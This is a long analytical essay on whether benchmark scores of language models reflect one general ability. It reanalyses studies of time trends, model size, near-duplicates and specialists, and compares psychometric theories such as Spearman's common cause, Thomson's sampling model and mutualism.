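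To remove the trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date. The line explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. The residuals measure how far each model scored above or below the level expected for its release date. All ten correlations between the benchmarks' residuals were positive, with a mean of 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the residuals' variance. So models that scored above the expected level on one benchmark mostly did so on the others.

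The trend accounts for more of the original factor than the drop from 90% to 77% suggests. Krakauer compares the remainders' mean correlation of 0.71 with the earlier mean of 0.82, but the 0.82 comes from a different set of benchmarks. For these five, a first component of 90% with nearly equal weights implies a mean correlation of about 0.87 before the trend is removed. If the trend explains 60% of each benchmark's variance, it contributes 0.60 to each correlation, and the remainders contribute 0.40 × 0.71, or 0.28. The total of 0.88 is close to 0.87, so roughly two-thirds of the correlation comes from the trend.

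A straight line may also remove too little of the trend over time. Krakauer's own growth curves for the best scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond level off. If scores on several benchmarks level off in the same way, that shared curve stays in the remainders and makes them correlate.

Krakauer also found that the first component explained 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven models from April to September 2024. Krakauer calls this the "rise and fall" of the general factor. Krakauer's explanation is that all the companies at first relied on larger models and more data, and then began to specialise, for example through extra training on code or longer reasoning before an answer.

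Seven models per period are too few to show that the percentage fell. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when measuring agreement between benchmarks, because results from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are included. The two percentages correspond to mean correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. For a single pair of benchmarks and seven models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.90, and from −0.09 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.71. Averaging over ten pairs reduces the uncertainty a little, but all ten depend on the same seven models.

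Krakauer argues that the time trend can't explain the fall because there is almost no trend within six months. This is reasonable for the second period, but the first lasted 13 months, and scores rose by between 9 (MMLU) and 34 (MATH) points a year. Average scores were also higher in the second period (80% compared with 59%), which left less room for models to differ. A smaller range of ability could explain the whole change. In a one-factor model with equal loadings, the share falls from 92% to 77% if the spread of general ability shrinks to slightly more than half its original size and nothing else changes.

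Krakauer's parallel analysis supports a general factor in both periods but not a second one, with second eigenvalues of 0.22 and 0.56. None of Krakauer's seven parallel analyses, which used different periods and sets of benchmarks, retained a second factor. These analyses don't test whether the first factor weakened, because they compare each period with unrelated scores rather than with the other period. A simple test would be to shuffle the 14 models between the periods many times and count how often a gap of at least 15 points appears.

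Krakauer ran a different test for change over time, adding models one at a time in order of release and recalculating the components on four benchmarks. The result was significant for early 2024 (p = 0.004). But consecutive samples differ by only one model, and Krakauer acknowledges that the test does not separate a time trend from a change in structure. As models were added, the first component's share peaked at 95.5% and ended at 93.3%. The evidence for an earlier rise is even weaker, because only three models from before March 2023 have enough scores.

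### What remains after the first component

Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is the correlations between benchmarks that remain after subtracting the first component from the scores of the 19 models. Seven of the ten were negative, with a mean of −0.24. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated positively (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. Krakauer concludes that progress in one area comes at the expense of another once the general factor is removed.

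The negative mean comes mostly from the subtraction. When all the benchmarks have nearly equal weights, as they do here, each model's remainders must add up to about zero, so a model with a positive remainder on one benchmark must have negative remainders elsewhere. For *k* benchmarks with equal remaining variance, the mean correlation must then be −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.25 for five. Krakauer's −0.24 is almost exactly what would appear without any trade-off.

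How the benchmarks group together is more informative than the signs of their correlations. When Krakauer removed only the time trend, the same two pairs had the highest correlations, at 0.90 for GSM8K with HumanEval and 0.86 for MATH with GPQA Diamond. The lowest was 0.47, for GSM8K with GPQA Diamond, so models that were unusually good at school arithmetic for their date were usually good at graduate-level science too. The benchmarks seem to form two clusters, but the data don't suggest that being good at one makes a model worse at the other.

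A single model can also change the factor in a sample this small. Adding DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees, which Krakauer describes as a change in what it means for a model to be generally intelligent. However, removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample of 19 models rotates the component by 5.6 degrees, and removing GPT-4 rotates it by 3.4. The 6.4-degree rotation is also small in absolute terms, with a cosine of 0.99 between the weights before and after.

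### Model size

Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so a sample with a wide range of sizes can produce a strong factor, just as a wide range of dates can. *One Capability or Many?* reports a correlation of about 0.6 between Ilić and Gignac's general factor and the number of parameters. Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variation in leaderboard scores to size, a figure that includes differences in the effect of size between benchmarks and types of model.

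In a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, Kearns argues that the general factor is essentially a proxy for model size. The thesis uses scores from 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BBH, one of the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The subtasks range from evaluating logical expressions to detecting sarcasm. For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the subtask.

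Subtracting these predictions weakened the factor but left most of it in place. The mean rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance across the 19 subtasks.

Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several underlying capabilities, and these capabilities, plus measurement error, produce the scores. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. In the structured model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by leaving out size.

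Another of Kearns's results weakens this conclusion. The structured model differs from the ordinary one by including size and by transforming the scores to allow for the S-shaped relation. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, almost the same as in the full model, so the transformation is enough to split the dominant factor. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, so a general factor could still lie above them, as in Burnell and colleagues' data. Size explained only 47% of the variation in the original dominant factor.

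Kearns also tested how well each approach predicts new results. Kearns left out one subtask at a time, estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, and used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how these capabilities relate to the missing subtask. Kearns then predicted the scores of the top 20% on that subtask. The approaches compared included one based on principal components and one that used only model size.

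| Basis of the prediction | Mean squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from a single subtask, on working out when events happened. Predictions from parameter count alone had more than twice the error of either method. This suggests that the general factor is not only a stand-in for size, because if it were, parameter counts should predict scores on a new subtask about as well as scores on other subtasks do.

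Whether to remove the effect of size or date depends on the research question. If larger models are more capable in general, removing the effect of size also removes part of the ability that the factor is supposed to measure. The remaining correlations show only whether a model that does better than others of its size on one task also tends to do better than them on the other tasks.

### Fine-tunes and other near-duplicates

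Near-duplicates like those Ilić and Gignac removed are common on public leaderboards, because developers often fine-tune an existing model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), merge it with another, or compress it to save memory. Hardy and colleagues stress that leaderboard submissions are therefore not independent observations. Treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and biases the estimated factor structure toward the largest families of models.

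In an extreme case, one developer uploads 100 slight variants of a strong model and another uploads 100 variants of a weak one. The table has 200 rows but little more information than two models would give. If the strong model scores higher on every benchmark, all the correlations will be close to 1. If each model scores higher on half of the benchmarks, the correlations between the two halves will be close to −1. Either result would appear extremely reliable under standard significance tests.

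Hardy and colleagues divided the variation in scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard among four sources and their combinations. The benchmark itself accounted for the largest share, about 43%. This share reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks, and standardising the scores removes it before any factor analysis. The contributor (mainly the account that submitted the model) accounted for about 9%, the architecture (the underlying model family and generation) for about 4%, and the type of tuning and deployment for about 2%.

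The contributor share probably reflects differences in training data, computing power and skill that the leaderboard doesn't record. The share stayed larger than the architecture share when Hardy and colleagues used finer or coarser categories. But it is uncertain which share is larger, because the 95% intervals overlap widely (3% to 13% for contributors and 2% to 10% for architecture).

Their figures also allow a rough comparison between a model's overall level and its profile across benchmarks. Contributor, architecture, tuning and combinations of these account for 27% of the variation. These effects raise or lower a model's scores on all benchmarks alike, as a general factor does. Combinations that involve the benchmark, as when a contributor's models are unusually good at mathematics, account for 15%, and another 15% is unexplained. Differences in level between these groups are therefore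 larger than differences in profile, but the differences in profile are still substantial.

Hardy and colleagues allow for related submissions when they estimate the effects of size and tuning, but not in their comparison of six factor structures. Repeating that comparison 400 times with new questions doesn't correct for related submissions, since the models stay the same. Ilić and Gignac's results are more reassuring because they remain stable under looser rules for duplicates.

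### The share of specialists

Date, size and duplicates can all make a factor look stronger. Specialists usually make it look weaker, and a small number can be enough.

Suppose that a group of generalists has standardised scores in mathematics and in writing that correlate at 0.8. Now add specialists that are like the generalists except for a shift of two standard deviations up on one score and two down on the other. Half of them are better at mathematics and half at writing, so the averages stay the same. If *p* is the share of specialists in the whole sample, the shifts add 4*p* to the variance of each score and subtract 4*p* from the covariance:

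correlation = (0.8 − 4*p*) / (1 + 4*p*)

| Share of specialists | Correlation between the two scores | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 5% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 10% | 0.29 | 64% |
| 20% | 0.00 | 50% |
| 50% | −0.40 | 70% |

When specialists make up one-fifth of the sample, the correlation is zero and there is no general factor, even though the scores correlate at 0.8 within each of the three groups (generalists, mathematics specialists and writing specialists). When specialists make up half the sample, the correlation is −0.4 and the first component explains 70% of the variance. Its two weights have opposite signs, so it measures whether a model is better at mathematics or at writing, not general ability. Someone who saw only the 70% figure could easily mistake it for evidence of general ability.

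These results depend on how extreme the specialists are and on whether they lose anything by specialising. If their scores shifted by one standard deviation instead of two, the correlation would still be 0.5 in a sample with one-fifth specialists. If they gained two standard deviations on one score and lost nothing on the other, they would weaken the factor without reversing it, and the correlation would be 0.56 when they made up one-fifth of the sample and 0.31 when they made up half.

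Krakauer's 39 models are all major releases from companies that build general-purpose systems, so the sample belongs in the top row of the table. The 90% figure describes how such systems differ from one another, and we can't infer from it how strong the factor would be in a sample with many specialists.

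## Is there one ability behind the factor, or many that rise together?

A strong general factor among language models could mean that the models differ in a single ability that affects all their scores, but the same correlations can arise without one. Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for the general factor in human test scores. Explaining the factor in language models requires a fifth, because developers decide which skills to pay for. The explanations lead to different expectations about what a system trained in one domain can do outside it.

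### A common cause

The simplest explanation is that people differ in one quantity that affects their performance on every test. Spearman had another argument for this besides the order of the correlations in his table. At a village school, he compared ratings of 24 children's intelligence with how finely the children could distinguish tones, shades and weights. The ratings correlated with the sensory tests at only 0.38 on average. But the ratings correlated with one another at 0.55, and the sensory tests at 0.25, so each set was a poor measure of what its members had in common. Correcting for this means dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25), which gives about 1. Spearman concluded that the ratings and the sensory tests had the same common element.

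The correction is very sensitive to error in a group of 24 children. If the sensory tests had correlated at 0.40 with one another instead of 0.25, the result would have been 0.81.

### Thomson's dice and the sampling model

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that overlap between tests can look like a general factor when there isn't one. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he replaced pupils' marks with throws of dice. Each "test" score was the total of a set of dice, and some dice counted toward several tests. If two tests have *n*₁ and *n*₂ dice and share *s* of them, their scores correlate at *s*/√(*n*₁*n*₂). For example, tests with 20 and 21 dice that share five correlate at 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

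Thomson's full design had ten tests and 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted toward only one test and 36 toward two or more. Although no die counted toward more than five tests, the expected correlations followed Spearman's order. They differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a second design, in which 19 dice counted toward every test. Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand test takers to tell the two designs apart. He and his students then threw the dice for a class of 36 imaginary boys, and the results passed Spearman's check for a general factor. Thomson concluded only that the mathematics left open whether general ability exists.

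Thomson had arranged the dice deliberately, so the experiment doesn't explain why real tests would overlap in such a convenient pattern. His later theory left the overlap to chance. Suppose the mind has *N* independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, each with variance *v*. One test draws a random fraction *p*₁ of them, another draws a random fraction *p*₂, and each score is the sum of the elements drawn. On average:

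- the tests share *p*₁*p*₂*N* elements, so their covariance is *p*₁*p*₂*Nv*
- their variances are *p*₁*Nv* and *p*₂*Nv*
- their correlation is *p*₁*p*₂*N* / √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

Two tests that each draw half of the elements therefore correlate at 0.5. Since √(*p*₁*p*₂) is the product of √*p*₁ and √*p*₂, the correlations are the same as if each test had a loading of √*p* on a single factor. The pattern is this regular only when there are many elements. When tests draw half of the elements, chance typically moves a correlation about 0.05 away from 0.5 if there are 100 elements, and about 0.17 if there are ten.

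Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived the theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009), and a follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), calls it "statistically indistinguishable" from Spearman's. Tredoux objects in *A Gaggle of g's* (2025) that the bonds are just general intelligence cut into pieces, because the theory assumes that any bond can help with any test. This is a fair criticism of the random version. But the pieces are independent of one another. If there were a single common cause, two people with the same total could not differ in their pieces, and one piece could not improve without the rest. With independent pieces, both are possible.

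A more serious difficulty is that the theory requires a lot of overlap between tests. The tests in Ilić and Gignac's battery correlated at 0.73 on average across language models. If each test sampled elements at random, it would have to draw on about 73% of all the elements to produce that correlation, which seems a lot for tests as different as history and mathematics.

### Mutualism

Abilities may also start out unrelated and come to correlate because each helps the others grow. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, described this process with equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another:

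d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ is its growth rate, and *K*ᵢ is the limit at which it would level off on its own. *M*ᵢⱼ is the coupling, or how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. People differ in their limits and growth rates, but the couplings are the same for everyone. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which for any ability above zero means that

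*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. Growth rates and starting levels have no effect on where it ends up. With two abilities that help each other equally, at a coupling of *m*, the solution is

*x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *mK*₂)/(1 − *m*²) and *x*₂ = (*K*₂ + *mK*₁)/(1 − *m*²)

If the two limits are independent and have the same variance *v*, each ability has variance *v*(1 + *m*²)/(1 − *m*²)², and the covariance between the two abilities is 2*mv*/(1 − *m*²)². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), or about 0.55 when *m* is 0.3.

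With more abilities, much weaker couplings are enough. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, giving the abilities independent limits and setting every coupling to 0.05. Two abilities on their own would correlate at only 0.10 with this coupling, but the 16 correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. The couplings don't have to be equal or even all positive. When they were stronger within four groups of abilities (0.08) than between them (0.02), the simulated scores fitted a model with four group factors and a general factor.

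Nothing in these simulated people corresponds to the general factor. One person may score high overall because of an unusually high limit on memory, and another because of an unusually high limit on language. Van der Maas and colleagues add that researchers have proposed many single causes of *g*, including mental speed, working memory and brain size, and that none is generally accepted. They name two findings that would count against mutualism: a measurable variable that correlates perfectly with *g*, and a strong general factor in infants, whose abilities have had little time to influence one another.

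Brain damage may help to distinguish mutualism from sampling, because it sometimes destroys one ability and spares others that normally correlate with it. Sampling does not easily explain this, since damage to shared elements should affect many tests. Mutualism explains it more easily if the abilities depended on one another only while they were developing.

### Process overlap

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, is a form of sampling in which the elements are psychological processes and the overlap is not random. Some processes, such as those used for reading or spatial reasoning, are specific to one domain. Executive attention processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, are involved in many kinds of test. No single process is necessary for every test.

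The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a formula for the chance of answering a question correctly, which can be written as

P = Π 1/(1 + exp(−*s*ₗ)), where *s*ₗ = Σ *a*ₗ(θₗₘ − *b*ₗ)

For each domain *l* that the question involves, *s*ₗ is the sum of the person's abilities θ on the relevant processes, adjusted for the question's difficulty *b* and discrimination *a*. Strength in one process can make up for weakness in another only within the same domain, because the chances of success in different domains are multiplied. Someone with a 90% chance of handling the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of handling the executive part has a 45% chance of solving it. If the executive chance falls to 10%, the chance of solving the puzzle can't exceed 10%, even with perfect spatial ability. Scores on many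 different tests correlate because executive processes limit performance on all of them.

Unlike Thomson's random sampling, this explains why some tests have higher loadings than others and why group factors exist. The theory's weak point is that it does not yet specify what the executive processes are or how they are related, as Conway, Kovacs and their co-authors acknowledge.

### Why a good fit cannot decide

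Suppose every pair of tests in a battery correlates at 0.5. A common cause produces this if each test has a loading of 0.71 on it. Random sampling produces it if each test draws on a random half of a shared pool of elements, and mutualism produces almost exactly the same result with 16 abilities and couplings of 0.05. Factor analysis uses only the correlations, so its results are the same in all three cases. Testing more people or more language models would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise, but it would not show which mechanism produced the correlations.

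A poor fit is slightly more informative than a good one. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that some versions of mutualism, such as one in which abilities are arranged in a circle and each helps only its neighbour, are not equivalent to any factor model. Correlations can therefore rule out particular versions of a theory, but not the whole theory, because a different choice of couplings or overlaps will usually reproduce the observed pattern.

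Krakauer tried to distinguish a real mechanism from a statistical artefact by checking whether benchmarks grouped the same way in two periods. After subtracting the first component within each period, four of the six correlations between four benchmarks kept the same sign. But on a battery of five, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13. Krakauer judged the results mixed. The agreement in signs is weak evidence, because there were only seven or eight models per period and subtracting the component makes most of the remaining correlations negative anyway. Even stable groups wouldn't point to a single cause, because fixed overlaps between tests or fixed couplings between abilities could also produce them.

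### Possible causes in language models

Krakauer is one of the few to apply the dispute between Spearman and Thomson to AI. In Krakauer's version, explaining the correlations by a shared mechanism, such as the transformer architecture that nearly all language models use, would be closer to Spearman's view. Explaining them by overlapping training data or general improvement over time would be closer to Thomson's.

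A factor describes differences between models, so something that every model shares can't cause those differences. If all models had the same architecture and the same kind of training data, neither could explain why some do better than others on every benchmark. The cause would have to be something that varies, such as the amount or quality of the data, or how efficiently each model learned from it.

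Like the time trend, differences in developers' spending could make skills correlate even if progress in one never helped the other. These differences are large and have no real counterpart in human intelligence. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) considers the possibility that skills are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want models with many skills. Companies with more money, staff and computing power would then produce models that are better at everything.

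The table separates the counterparts that have been proposed for AI from those that are only analogies with the human theories.

| Explanation | Possible counterpart in language models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A general mechanism that works better in some models than in others | Krakauer; Epoch AI |
| Sampling | Training data that are useful for many benchmarks | Krakauer |
| Sampling | Circuits (groups of components inside a model that carry out one computation) that many tasks use | Analogy |
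| Mutualism | Skills that help one another during training | Analogy |
| Process overlap | A few requirements that many tasks share, such as keeping track of a long text | Analogy |
| Shared investment | Developers who pay to improve every skill | Epoch AI |

Several of these could be true at once. A large budget allows training on more data, that training may produce circuits that many tasks use, and those circuits may make further skills easier to learn.

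### Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" generality

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, searched its own collection of benchmark scores for evidence of which explanation is right. It kept benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best result when there were several reasoning settings. It then converted the scores to logits, filled each missing score with an average from the five most similar models, and calculated the principal components.

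The first component accounted for about half of the variance. All its weights were positive, and the largest were for GPQA Diamond (0.30), the programming benchmark Aider polyglot (0.29) and a set of competition mathematics problems (0.28). That share is well below the 75% or more found in several earlier studies, perhaps because Epoch AI's benchmarks were more varied and included tests of video understanding, computer use and factory-building in a video game.

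In a parallel analysis, the first component was clearly larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The second component had positive weights for tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights for visual tests and very hard mathematics.

| | Benchmarks with the largest weights on the second component |
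|---|---|
| Positive | The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35), Factorio Learning Environment (0.33) |
| Negative | VideoMME (−0.35), VPCT (−0.28), FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26) |

The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agentic tasks, and its models were strong at those but not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

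The way Epoch AI filled in missing scores may have exaggerated this component. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, so the filled-in values would tend to come from the same family. This makes the family's profile look more uniform than the actual results justify. Random data without such gaps are therefore not a fair comparison. The finding would be stronger if it also held among models with complete scores.

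Epoch AI uses the component to discuss two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each require their own work, but developers do all of it because customers want the results.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's go-playing program, was superhuman at go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next piece of text on the web, but they soon overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. They may have learned one general ability or a great many separate ones, since web text contains examples of translation, summaries, arithmetic and much else.

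Epoch AI regards Claudiness as only slight evidence for the contingent world. It thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy data for each industry if improvement in one area carried over to all the others. But developers could be buying specialised data even if training transfers very well.

Sampling and mutualism fall between the explanation with one ability and the explanation with many separate abilities. Both involve many abilities, but work on one partly benefits others, and the important question is how much.

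### What transfer would reveal

An experimenter can train a model further on one skill and measure what happens to the others. This is more informative than another table of scores because a single ability and many that rise together can produce the same correlation, but they would lead to different results in this experiment.

Suppose that coding and mathematics correlate at 0.55 across models, and that extra training on code raises a model's coding score by one standard deviation. The table shows the expected gain in mathematics if both tests have equal loadings, draw on the same number of elements, or help each other equally.

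| Explanation | Expected gain in mathematics (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Common cause, and the training raises the general ability | 1.00 |
| Common cause, but the training raises only what is specific to coding | 0 |
| Sampling, and the training improves all the elements that coding uses | 0.55 |
| Mutualism with a coupling of 0.3, and the training raises the limit on coding | 0.30 |
| Shared investment and no transfer | 0 |

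Under sampling, mathematics gains 0.55 because it uses 55% of the elements that coding uses. Under mutualism, raising the limit on coding by one unit raises coding by 1/(1 − *m*²) and mathematics by *m*/(1 − *m*²), so mathematics gains 30% as much as coding. A correlation of 0.55 is therefore compatible with full transfer, partial transfer or none.

One such experiment would not settle the question, because a gain of zero fits two rows of the table. Training in several domains, one at a time, would give more evidence. If training on code, chemistry and chess each improved all the other skills by similar amounts, a common cause would be the natural explanation. If training on code improved mathematics a lot but history hardly at all, overlap or mutual help would be more likely. The training data for each domain would have to exclude material from the other domains, because a model trained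 on code that includes mathematical software also learns some mathematics.

A benchmark's loading doesn't show how useful training on it would be. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated two cases. In the first, one ability strongly influenced all the others, and in the second, all the others strongly influenced that ability. It had the highest loading in both cases, but improving it would help the other abilities much more in the first. For the same reason, they argue, training people's working memory may not raise their general intelligence, even though working memory correlates highly with *g*.

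Other interventions could distinguish sampling from mutualism. If tasks correlate because they use the same circuits, disabling those circuits should damage performance on many tasks at once. If they correlate because skills helped one another during training, disabling one skill afterwards may leave the rest intact, as brain damage sometimes does. Researchers could also compare many models early in training, when skills should still be nearly unrelated if mutualism is correct. They would have to look very early, because in the simulations by van der Maas and colleagues most of the general factor appeared before average ability had risen much.

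The evidence is mostly observational and suggests that transfer has limits. Two examples are Claude's profile and Burnell and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models scored higher on reasoning but lower on predicting ordinary text. If a single ability determined all scores, a change in training would raise both or lower both. Neither example shows that transfer is small in general, since the models also differed in many other ways.

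Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark whose questions did not appear in the training data, and checking whether the scores still follow the general component. A close match would support deep generality. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for them. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, so the unusual tests available could be a biased sample.

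### A system trained in only one domain

If a common cause is behind the factor, a specialist that excels in a domain heavily dependent on that cause probably has high general ability, and it should do well elsewhere once it can understand the task. In a domain with a low loading on the factor, a system can excel through skills that are useful for nothing else, as may be the case with AlphaGo.

Under sampling, a specialist has the elements that its own domain uses and lacks the others. A specialist whose domain draws on half of all elements will have about half of what any other test requires, and one whose domain draws on 5% will have about 5%. Performance on other tests therefore depends more on the breadth of the training domain than on how well the specialist performs in it.

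In mutualism's growth equation, the whole right-hand side is multiplied by the ability's current level, so an ability that starts at zero stays at zero however strong the others become. Mathematical ability can improve a language model's weak knowledge of chemistry, but it can't create an ability to read in a system that has no means of processing text. Under process overlap, too, lacking one requirement can be enough to cause failure. A system that calculates perfectly but has only a 5% chance of understanding a written problem will solve at most 5% of such problems.

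If the factor comes from shared investment, the correlations among general-purpose models would exist because their developers chose to improve many skills at once. A specialist's developer made a different choice, so there would be no reason to expect the specialist to be good at anything its developer did not fund.

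## What does a factor found across many models say about a single model?

The step from a population of models to one system often takes this form:

1. Language models share a strong general factor.
2. This model has a high score on that factor.
3. Therefore this model is general.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The general factor describes how models differ from one another, and a factor score describes one model's position among them. Generality, in the sense that matters for regulation, is the range of tasks that one system can do. The conclusion follows only if any model with a high factor score also does well on most of the battery. This is usually true of generalists, but it can be far from true of specialists.

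### Level and breadth

Suppose a battery has five benchmarks and every pair correlates at 0.7. A model's factor score is then 0.22 times the sum of its standardised scores.

| Model | Scores on the five benchmarks | Sum | Factor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.10 |
| Uneven | 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 1.10 |
| Specialist | 6, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

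The even and uneven models get the same factor score, although one is above average on every benchmark and the other on only two. The specialist outranks the average model and, if the scores are normally distributed, about two-thirds of all models, even though about 84% of models beat it on each of the four benchmarks outside its speciality. A system can reach a score of +6 by getting 70% on a benchmark with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of ten points.

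The factor score therefore measures a model's overall level, not its breadth. A law that restricted every system with a factor score above 0.3 would cover this specialist and exempt the average generalist. A plain average or any other weighted sum has the same weakness, because a very high score on one benchmark can offset low scores on others.

Two equally narrow specialists can also have very different factor scores because one of them excels on a benchmark with a higher loading. In a one-factor model, a benchmark's weight in the factor score is proportional to λ/(1 − λ²), where λ is its loading. A benchmark with a loading of 0.9 therefore gets about seven times the weight of one with a loading of 0.5.

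### A position among other models

A factor score also depends on which other models are in the sample. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) illustrates this with an imaginary man, John, whose score of 1 on *g* means only that 84% of the population has a lower value. Unlike whether he smokes, John's score depends on other people. It would fall to 0 if he became less able, but also if he stayed the same and the population mean rose by one standard deviation.

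The same thing happens to language models whenever developers release better ones. If the mean on every benchmark rises by one standard deviation and the spread stays the same, the even model in the table drops from 1.10 to 0, although it can still do everything it could before. If it were the only language model, it would have no factor score. It could still do a range of tasks, so its breadth is more like John's smoking than like his position on *g*.

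### Structure between models and within one model

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that a factor found in differences between people does not describe how any one person works. Assuming that it does is a fallacy of division, the mistake of applying what is true of a whole to each of its parts. In the paper's example, Einstein is given the number series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 in an intelligence test. He holds the numbers in working memory, tries out rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence is a concept for explaining why some people solve more such problems than others, and is not one of the steps Einstein takes.

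A general factor that explains 75% of the variance between language models does not make any model's ability 75% general. Similarly, Borsboom and colleagues point out that genes can account for 90% of the differences in height between people without making any one person's height 90% genetic.

The relation between two abilities can even have one sign across individuals and the opposite sign within an individual. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) gives the example of typing. People who type faster make fewer errors, because good typists are both fast and accurate. But someone who is forced to type faster makes more errors.

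The same reversal could occur in language models. Suppose three developers each give a model extra training in mathematics, and this makes it worse at writing. The table shows each model's mathematics score followed by its writing score.

| | Before the training | Halfway | After the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30, 40 | 35, 35 | 40, 30 |
| Model B | 50, 60 | 55, 55 | 60, 50 |
| Model C | 70, 80 | 75, 75 | 80, 70 |

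At each stage, the correlation between mathematics and writing scores across the three models is 1, so a single factor explains all the variance. Within each model, the correlation over time is −1. An analyst who tested the models only once would find the general factor and might wrongly expect a model that improves in mathematics to improve in writing too.

In 2004, the psychologist Peter Molenaar set out the conditions under which the two kinds of structure must agree. *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) explains that the process has to be ergodic. For normally distributed scores, this means that every individual must follow the same statistical model, and that the model must stay constant over time, with no trend in the average. If either condition fails, there is no general rule for deriving one structure from the other. Learning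 violates the second condition, so a language model in training violates it too. A sample that mixes specialists and generalists probably violates the first.

The mismatch can be hard to notice. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which one person's scores over time followed one factor, another's followed two, and so on. A model with only one or two factors fitted everyone's scores at a single moment very well, even if most of the simulated people had a different structure.

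Real people also show a mismatch. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020), Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues tested 101 adults aged 20 to 31 on nine tasks of perceptual speed, working memory and memory for past events. Each person completed about 100 daily sessions over roughly six months. The correlations between tasks over time differed from person to person, and *g* was much less prominent within people than between them.

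This is good evidence that the structures can differ, but it doesn't measure how broad anyone's abilities are. Day-to-day changes in performance may reflect motivation or practice rather than whether someone is good at many things. A released language model with fixed weights has no such daily changes, so the closest equivalent would be a series of tests during its training. Testing a model once on five benchmarks gives five scores and no correlations, so neither kind of structure can be computed from its results alone.

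The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objects to the argument of Borsboom and colleagues on the grounds that, if *g* causes differences in test scores across a population, changing the *g* of at least some individuals must change their scores. Borsboom replies that an individual's position would also change if the rest of the population changed, so the causal claim need not be about anything inside that individual. But Borsboom finds a purely population-level reading of *g* unsatisfying, because research on topics such as "genes for intelligence" makes little sense under it.

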